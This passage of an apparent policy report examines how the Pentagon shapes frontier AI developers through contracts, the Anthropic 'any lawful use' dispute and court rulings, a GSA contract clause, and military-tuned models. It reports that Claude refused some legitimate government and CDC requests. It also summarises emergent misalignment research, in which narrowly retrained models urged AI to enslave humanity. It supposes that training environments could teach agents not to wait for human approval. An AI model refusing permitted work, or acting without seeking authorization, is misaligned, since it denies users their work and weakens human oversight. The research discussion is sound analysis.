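The contract ceiling was a much larger share of xAI's revenue in 2025, although the initial obligation was only about half a percent of its annualized revenue. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, also launches military satellites, so it may have more at stake in its relationship with the Pentagon than xAI's contract suggests.

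### What else gives the Pentagon influence

A customer that provides little revenue may still influence companies that expect it to buy more later. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar restriction the following year, according to The Intercept. Both changes came before the companies' prototype agreements, so the agreements didn't cause them. The companies might have made the changes in the hope of winning military work, but the order of events isn't enough to show whether they did.

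Low prices are another sign that the companies wanted more than immediate revenue. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). The next month, it announced a price of $0.42 per agency for xAI's Grok (GSA, 2025). The companies may have wanted federal employees to get used to their products before prices rose, and may also have wanted the prestige of a government customer.

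Prestige is hard to measure, and military work can also damage a company's reputation. OpenAI faced a backlash over its classified deal, and hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work.

Security approvals give the Pentagon more concrete influence, because a company can't sell AI for classified work unless its product, or a partner's, is approved for that work. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that Microsoft's cloud service with OpenAI models had approval for the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own award. But approval makes the military dependent on the few products that have it. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's order to stop using Anthropic's services.

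Contracts also bring companies closer to senior officials, which often gives the companies influence over the government. The Army has commissioned technology executives as officers, including Meta's Andrew Bosworth and Palantir's Shyam Sankar. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the nine AI companies' spending on defence lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. It also quotes Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, who said the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley. She concluded that the department had to adapt the way it buys technology to its suppliers.

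The Pentagon's most powerful tool is probably the threat of exclusion, because it can affect business far beyond the military. When Anthropic refused to allow classified use without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, Hegseth responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and also work for the Pentagon, so a broad reading of that order threatened much more than $100 million a year. Kahn (2026) judged in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that the designation was likely to slow Anthropic's growth.

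Anthropic still didn't accept the terms, and a federal judge later overturned the ban. If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic's revenue grew enormously during the dispute. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the dispute, but the pressure didn't cripple the company. Warren cites a report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The Pentagon can apply such pressure more easily when it has several suppliers, because it has less to lose if one refuses.

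The threat may have influenced other companies more than its target. OpenAI reached its classified deal on 27 February 2026, during the dispute, and Google's agreement became public in May. But this timing is weak evidence that fear persuaded them, because xAI had reached a similar deal by 23 February, before Hegseth's order, and all three companies had agreed the previous summer to build military prototypes.

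### France and China

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops general-purpose AI models. The agreement gives all the services access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI, so a contract of the same size would be a larger share of Mistral's revenue. Mistral also markets itself to civilian customers as a European alternative to American suppliers. Those customers already want models that run on local computers, so if the French military requested them too, its influence on Mistral would be hard to separate from theirs.

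The Chinese evidence is mostly about models that the armed forces can use without a contract with the developer. Reuters (2025) found about a dozen tenders issued that year by Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. A contractor can install these models without paying DeepSeek or asking it to change anything. The tenders therefore show that the military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but not that it influences their design. The Chinese government has other ways to put pressure on DeepSeek that wouldn't appear in a tender.

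## Contract terms on permitted use, from the Pentagon to civilian agencies

A contract for an AI model sets its price and what the buyer may do with it. Frontier developers publish usage policies listing what customers may not do, and some of those policies once ruled out most military work. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its officials to stop accepting such limits. Two months later the agency that buys for civilian departments proposed a clause with a similar effect. Permitted use is therefore one of the few areas with both a written military requirement and a written civilian proposal that may derive from it.

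### The developers' own limits

OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons. It said the old wording had left unclear whether the company could do national security work it approved of, such as helping DARPA with cybersecurity tools.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

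These changes applied to the published rules for every customer. They probably made little difference to most customers, since organizations such as banks and hospitals rarely want help with weapons.

A developer can relax its terms for one customer without changing them for others, as Anthropic did when it wrote a separate, looser policy for the military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military policy in force in January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

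### The order of January 2026

In the strategy memo that called for an "AI-first" force, the Department of War (2026) also wrote that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

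An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a system for every purpose the law permits, even if the developer's policy forbids it. The term doesn't legalise anything, but it changes who decides when the law is unclear or has no rule. The government's own lawyers decide first, and only a court or Congress can overrule them. With a usage policy, the developer can forbid a lawful use and cut off a customer who does it anyway.

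The term also governs which uses are permitted, but a model can still refuse a request the contract allows or comply with one it forbids. Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, according to the California court. The company couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

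The Pentagon made this demand of Anthropic before it became general policy. In autumn 2025, during talks about offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic's later court petition dates the demand to September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

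From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

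Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X, along with his ban on contractors doing business with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

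### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and existing law already govern the armed forces, and that a supplier that adds its own rules overrides both. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael made a more practical argument in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A ship's crew with half a minute to stop an incoming missile wouldn't have time to make that call.

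The department also worries that a supplier opposed to a particular use could train its next model to avoid it. The military has to keep replacing old models with new ones, and nobody can fully inspect a large language model to check for such changes. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about a tool the military depends on. In his view, a company is free to criticise the government and to decline its business.

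The department said it had no plans for either of the disputed uses. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes department spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that is right, the limits would not have blocked anything the military planned to do at the time, and it objected to a supplier setting them.

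Anthropic replied that it did not want a role in military command. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His argument was about gaps in the law and the weaknesses of the models.

Anthropic held that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to lawfully buy records of people's movements from a data broker without a warrant. Human analysts reading those records could follow only a few people closely, but a language model could use them to build profiles of millions. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

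Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

Parnell's assurance is weak because it describes only what the department wanted in February 2026. An "any lawful use" term would still apply if the department changed its position, and Directive 3000.09 already includes a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human input. The account of the real-time call is also uncertain, since the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from the usage limits.

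Anthropic's reliability argument also has a weakness, because the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it. The buyer can therefore judge reliability for itself, and a contractual ban adds protection only when the buyer judges badly. The surveillance argument is stronger because testing can't fill a gap in the law. The Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress, not a company, should fill that gap, but an "any lawful use" term leaves it open until Congress does.

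### What OpenAI said and what its contract said

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline and said the agreement had similar limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The contract passages that OpenAI published allow the department to use the system for all lawful purposes. They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, this forbids much less than OpenAI's summary suggests. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it, but this does not restrict what the 2023 version of the directive already allows.

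Within days, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a statement to the surveillance wording that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because it says "intentionally", the statement does not rule out the accidental collection that worried Anthropic.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems around them, and have cleared staff involved. A cloud-only model is of little use inside a weapon that may lose its connection. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater", but he was criticising a direct competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even where the law allowed the use, while OpenAI accepted the law as the limit and tried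 to control the product instead.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction later that month. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation had little support. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, although the department's regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only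 the risk of tampering with updates. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin accepted that the department is free to choose another supplier.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

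| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data or other manipulation |
| How the court read it | Covert hostile acts | Control over what a product does, whatever the motive |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

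The difference in wording explains much of the split. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the statute's sense, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges also said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision.

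The majority's reading could affect other companies, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so manipulates its products in this sense. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But a developer that wants military customers now has a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to sell them models that refuse less. Other customers would notice only if the developer made the same change to its general models.

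The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. No decision on the request was public by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in department work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

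### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) published its draft clause on 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth signed the designations, and gave companies two weeks to comment. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

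The draft went further than the "any lawful use" order by stating that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies. But it added that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Suppliers would presumably have had to switch off any filters they had placed around the model, but could have left trained refusals in place. The draft did not explain how to tell whether a trained refusal was lawful caution or a discretionary policy.

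The clause would also have reached companies with no government contract. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document-analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to answer for the developer of the underlying model, even if it bought access through a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

Other parts of the draft, by contrast, called for more human control over civilian AI, even while the government was fighting a supplier over limits on autonomous weapons. Suppliers would have to give agencies a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". An agent would have to summarise the steps between a request and its result, including its decision points and the sources it used. Agencies would not have to use these controls, so an official could still let an agent run unattended.

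The draft would also have made it harder for suppliers to use government work in their commercial products. They could not have used government data to improve models for other customers, and only the government could have used the versions they customised for it. The Chinese police contracts, by contrast, appear to have helped companies' commercial products because the companies could reuse the data.

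Industry objected to the draft, and GSA published a new one on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the new draft as pulling back from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, and PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence. The ban on refusals was part of the earlier licence, so that ban probably weakened too.

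GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect for new GSA solicitations on 19 October. Officials may also add it to existing contracts. The clause is a "class deviation", which means GSA can use it immediately and turn it into a formal regulation later, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains.

The final clause still overrides suppliers' commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The override matters less than it did in March because it applies only where the two texts conflict, and the licence is now narrower, so it conflicts with fewer usage policies. The oversight duty remains but is weaker. Suppliers must provide "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, and the summary covers the steps a system records, not the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's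 *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Suppliers still may not train on government data without permission, but they can keep general improvements that do not draw on or reveal it.

### The Pentagon or the White House as the source

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the GSA clause came from the Pentagon's demand. The Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses" by autumn 2025, and GSA's draft came out eight weeks after Hegseth made the demand general policy. GSA had also taken a side in the dispute. On 27 February it announced that it "stands with the President" and suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. In an analysis of the March draft published by Mondaq, a law firm concluded that the clause turned the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI supplier.

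The publication date doesn't show when GSA wrote the draft, though. The document is dated February 2026, and GSA has dated the first draft to January, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The draft therefore probably predates the ultimatum to Anthropic, and GSA may have been working on it when Hegseth signed his memo.

The draft's references suggest that it follows White House policy. It cites memos from the White House budget office and Executive Order 14319, a 2025 order against ideological bias in the government's AI, but not Hegseth's Pentagon memo. That memo reflects the same policy, since the paragraph that orders "any lawful use" language also rejects models with ideological "tuning". GSA was following the White House on AI purchasing well before the draft or the memo. When it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main purchasing list in August 2025,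 its officials linked the decision to the president's AI Action Plan, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports.

White House policy explains most of the clause but not the broad licence, because the executive order covers truthfulness and neutrality, not a right to every lawful use. The Pentagon made the earliest known demand that a frontier developer grant that right. But the phrase "lawful government purpose" is weak evidence that the licence came from the Pentagon, because federal rules on sensitive unclassified information have defined that phrase since 2016. Civilian agencies also had their own reason to dislike refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

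A common White House source better explains the clause as a whole. The broad licence may well have come from the Pentagon, and the dates are consistent with the origin test. But this account does not meet the path test, because no known draft, email or shared author connects the two texts. The counterfactual is also doubtful, since an administration that objected on principle to suppliers' limits might have written the licence without the Pentagon's example.

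Even if the licence came from the Pentagon, its original version lasted only about three months, as a proposal. It would have applied to suppliers' work for the government but not to their dealings with private customers. GSA backed down after companies objected, whereas the Pentagon kept its terms when one company objected and found other suppliers.

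## Models tuned for military customers

A contract can permit a use that the model still refuses, so some military customers have wanted developers to change the models themselves. Whether these changes affect anyone else depends on how a developer makes the military version, because it shares only some stages of development with the public version.

### How a developer makes a military version

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it doesn't yet follow instructions reliably. In later training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that score well. This stage shapes most of the model's habits, including which requests it refuses and when it stops to ask its user. Finally, the developer adds safeguards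 around the finished model, including standing instructions supplied before each conversation and classifiers, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers.

A military version almost certainly shares its pretraining with the public one. The money the Pentagon first committed to each developer would not pay for pretraining a frontier model for one customer. Copying an existing model and training the copy further is much cheaper. The two versions then have separate weights, so changing one does not affect the other. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and change only the safeguards.

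A military requirement can affect the public version of a model if it influences work done before the developer copies the model to make a military version, or if the developer later reuses something from the military version in a general model.

| Stage | What the developer does | How a military requirement could reach the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict text | The developer adds data with military customers in mind, and every version inherits the result |
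| Later training | Rewards the answers and actions it wants | The developer reuses military examples, tasks or rules for the general model |
| Testing | Compares candidate models and picks one to release | Scores on military tests help decide which candidate the public gets |
| Safeguards | Adds instructions and filters around the model | The developer loosens them for everyone instead of for one customer |

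### Claude Gov, ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Mil

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a developer changing a model's behaviour for national security customers. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article on the D.C. Circuit ruling, reports from the court record that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Caution about documents marked secret makes some sense in a public model, since the user may have no right to them, but it hinders an analyst whose job is to read them.

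In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies working in classified environments. According to Anthropic, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are better at certain languages and at interpreting cybersecurity data. The company put them through the same safety testing as its other models. It based them on feedback from government customers, which its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, also credits in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

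Civilian customers could also benefit from better language skills and better analysis of cyberattacks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't reveal whether the company built these improvements for Claude Gov and later added them to its general Claude models, or the other way round. It also gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how much refusals changed.

Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) notes that the content of Claude Gov's constitution is unclear, and infers that the model would refuse less than ordinary Claude but still sometimes refuse. He thinks those refusals would likely cover mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on these two uses were purely contractual, which counts against that last inference,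 though a model might still refuse such requests because of its general training.

OpenAI's government products are mostly its ordinary ones in a more secure setting. The company described ChatGPT Gov as "an additional way to access OpenAI’s frontier models" (R&D World), which suggests that only the delivery changed. In June 2025, OpenAI also began offering custom models for national security, but only on "a limited basis" (The American Bazaar, 2025).

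ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. The Department of War describes it as "a familiar commercial experience" that is "tailored to warfighter needs", and says it supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its named features are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which ordinary ChatGPT users would recognise. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT Mil and Grok are both approved for sensitive but unclassified data.

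The setting in which a military product is used can make it less capable. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's experience, and it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, but it suggests that a military customer may get less autonomy than a bank even when it wants more.

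Separate versions also take time. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July. A developer that must adapt and test every new model twice has a reason to put the military's changes into the general model and maintain only one. That would make sense only if the changes didn't bother its other customers, who are far more numerous.

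### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A disputed contract text is the strongest documentary evidence that the Pentagon wanted a different kind of model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, numbered P00003, which the government released in the outlet's lawsuit. The agreement's deliverables include the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines Mission Models as OpenAI models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't explain what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

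A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day. The dispute is over whether that version contained the phrase.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. "We rejected that language," he said, adding that the department agreed to remove it.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael, then said it might be a draft but he wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version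 and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, added that the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

Bliss's statement would be true even if the February contract had contained the phrase and a later version had replaced it. OpenAI's denial is harder to reconcile with that possibility, because Evans said the company never agreed to such language and that the executed agreement doesn't include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The simplest explanation is that someone released the wrong file, but neither party has produced the signed text, which would settle the question.

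The next version, OpenAI's agreement of 27 February, covers classified networks. It has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it, as well as a section on "System Oversight". The heading shows that the work on Mission Models remained in the contract, but the redactions hide how the final text defines them.

If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon proposed language asking for a model that rarely refuses, and the company turned it down. That would be good evidence for the origin test, although Claude Gov was already refusing less about eight months earlier. It would not be evidence of spillover, because the request was for a separate model.

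People also disagree about what such a model would be like. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also mean that the model had stopped rejecting routine work, such as summarising an intercepted threat. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the classified deal, says the company is not supplying "guardrails off" models and keeps control of its own safeguards. It adds that other developers had "reduced or removed" theirs for national security work, but does not name them or give evidence. OpenAI was defending a controversial contract at the time, and its statement does not rule out a model that refuses less than public ChatGPT but still has classifiers around it.

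An agent that refuses fewer requests does not necessarily act with less human authorization. It could accept every lawful request but wait for approval at each step, while another agent could refuse many requests and carry out the rest without asking anyone. The legible parts of the disputed text do not address approval.

### Whether a narrow change stays narrow

Researchers have shown that developers can make a model refuse less often after its main training, but it is harder to predict what else will change. The best-known evidence is a study by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, on what they call emergent misalignment, where harmful behaviour appears across many subjects after training on just one.

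Researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language press summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained model did so more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers also asked both models questions unrelated to code. On a chosen set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, the retrained model suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice on other subjects.

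The effect also appeared in a model from Alibaba, so it isn't specific to OpenAI's training. Betley and colleagues suggest that teaching a model to behave badly at one task reinforces bad behaviour more generally, but Nature Asia notes in its English summary that how it spreads remains unclear. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, stressed that the broad effects arise "in some cases", not whenever someone trains a model on a narrow task.

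Later work has reproduced the effect with other kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the results of training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 41 percent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56 to 46 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered reduced the misaligned rate to between 21 and 24 percent.

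Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why training a model on a narrow task makes its answers to some unrelated questions misaligned but not others. They found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that the model's internal activity before the training helps predict which answers will be affected. They also varied the pace of training, but found no convincing case of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training task and on unrelated questions. This fits the idea that one set of weights serves many tasks, which makes it difficult to change one behavior alone.

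These results make it plausible that training a general model to satisfy a military customer could also change how the same model behaves for a hospital or a bank. But the experiments are a poor guide to the size of that effect, because the researchers used harmful or reckless training data. Training a model to translate intercepted messages for cleared analysts may have no such side effect.

The experiments do not show whether side effects spread between separately trained versions of a model. Betley and colleagues gave a copy of GPT-4o extra training, and the original still gave no misaligned answers. Similarly, extra training could make Claude Gov behave strangely without affecting the Claude that the public uses. Military users would be the most exposed to an unexpected side effect.

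### Four ways back to the public version

A later public model inherits something from a military version only if the developer carries it over, which could happen through feedback data, test sets, training environments or company policy. There is much more public evidence about some of these routes than others.

Developers often use feedback data, meaning users' conversations and ratings, in later training. The public evidence mostly suggests that this data doesn't pass from military users back into civilian models. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it won't use data from the platform to train or improve its "public or commercial models", and Fortune (2026) reports a similar limit for ChatGPT Mil. According to AIChief, Ramasamy stated in a court declaration that Anthropic can't even see what government users type into Claude.

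These are the companies' own assurances, and OpenAI's wording would still let it train government models on the data. The assurances also don't cover what staff learn by talking to customers. Anthropic built Claude Gov on feedback from government customers, so it can evidently learn what they want without reading their conversations. An engineer who hears that Claude is bad at long intelligence reports might then fix the same weakness in the models lawyers use.

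The evidence is clearer for test sets, because the contracts let the Pentagon share its own, though The Intercept's account doesn't show that any developer used one. The Pentagon could share a score more easily than the test itself. If it ran a classified test on two candidate models and reported only which did better, the developer could act on the result without seeing the questions.

A training environment is a simulated workplace in which an agent practises tasks and receives a score. Of the routes from military to civilian AI, reusing these environments could most directly affect whether agents seek human authorization. Suppose a military environment gave an agent two minutes to reroute a supply convoy and deducted points whenever it waited for a person to reply. With enough practice, the agent could learn not to ask. If the developer also used that environment to train its general model,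 an office agent built on the model might act without asking too.

The Intercept's reports on the contracts don't mention training environments, though the redacted deliverables could include them. Even if they did, it would be hard to know whether developers would have trained agents the same way without military demand. A commercial coding agent that stops every few minutes for approval also finishes fewer tasks, so developers have commercial reasons to reward agents that continue without it.

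The last route, company policy, would affect public models if a developer rewrote the general rules it trains them on to suit the military. The known examples suggest that developers write separate rules for military work. OpenAI's promise that its models support "all lawful uses" applied to GenAI.mil, and the principles it published in July 2026, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), set limits on its national security work. More than a year after OpenAI's first Pentagon contract, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. One request is a very small test, but repeating such tests across many subjects and model versions would reveal a change.

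The government's best-documented attempt to shape how models answer came from the White House, and the Pentagon followed it. In December 2025, under that year's executive order on ideological bias, the White House budget office told agencies to require models that are truthful and politically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the Pentagon gave its buyers matching contract templates on 20 October 2026. Some suppliers may also have to disclose changes they make to a developer's model, including extra training and filters. The budget office's rules don't bind national security systems, though the office encourages agencies to apply them there. If a developer retrained its general model to comply, the Pentagon would be one of many government customers behind the change.

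## Models that must run without a connection

A jammed drone loses contact with both its pilot and its developer, but most general-purpose models that run offline lose contact only with the developer. An intelligence agency or a bank can install one in an air-gapped data centre, on computers physically separated from outside networks, where staff still type requests and read the answers. An agent there can wait for human authorization as easily as one on the internet, so disconnection mainly changes who controls the model after delivery.

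### Weights, memory and updates

An ordinary request to ChatGPT or Claude goes to a data centre that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and the model's weights stay there. An offline customer needs a copy of the weights on its own premises and enough hardware to run them. The model also has to work without web searches, and its knowledge becomes more outdated until someone installs a newer version.

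A customer that holds the weights of a closed model, such as Google's Gemini, may not control them, because the licence usually forbids copying or retraining the model. The customer can do both with an open-weight model.

Memory usually decides which models fit. Each parameter (one of the learned numbers that make up the weights) takes up a certain number of bits, and a byte has eight bits, so:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

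Beam, an open-weight model from the American startup Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The table compares the memory Beam needs with that of a laptop with 32 gigabytes (GB) and a server whose eight Nvidia B200 chips have about 1,440 GB in total.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for Beam's weights | On the laptop | On the server |
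|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,002 GB | 31 times too big | Fits, using 70% of the memory |
| 4 | 250.5 GB | 8 times too big | Fits, using 17% of the memory |

Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 4 rounds it to one of 16 values instead of one of 65,536, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a customer can't fill all of the server's memory with weights.

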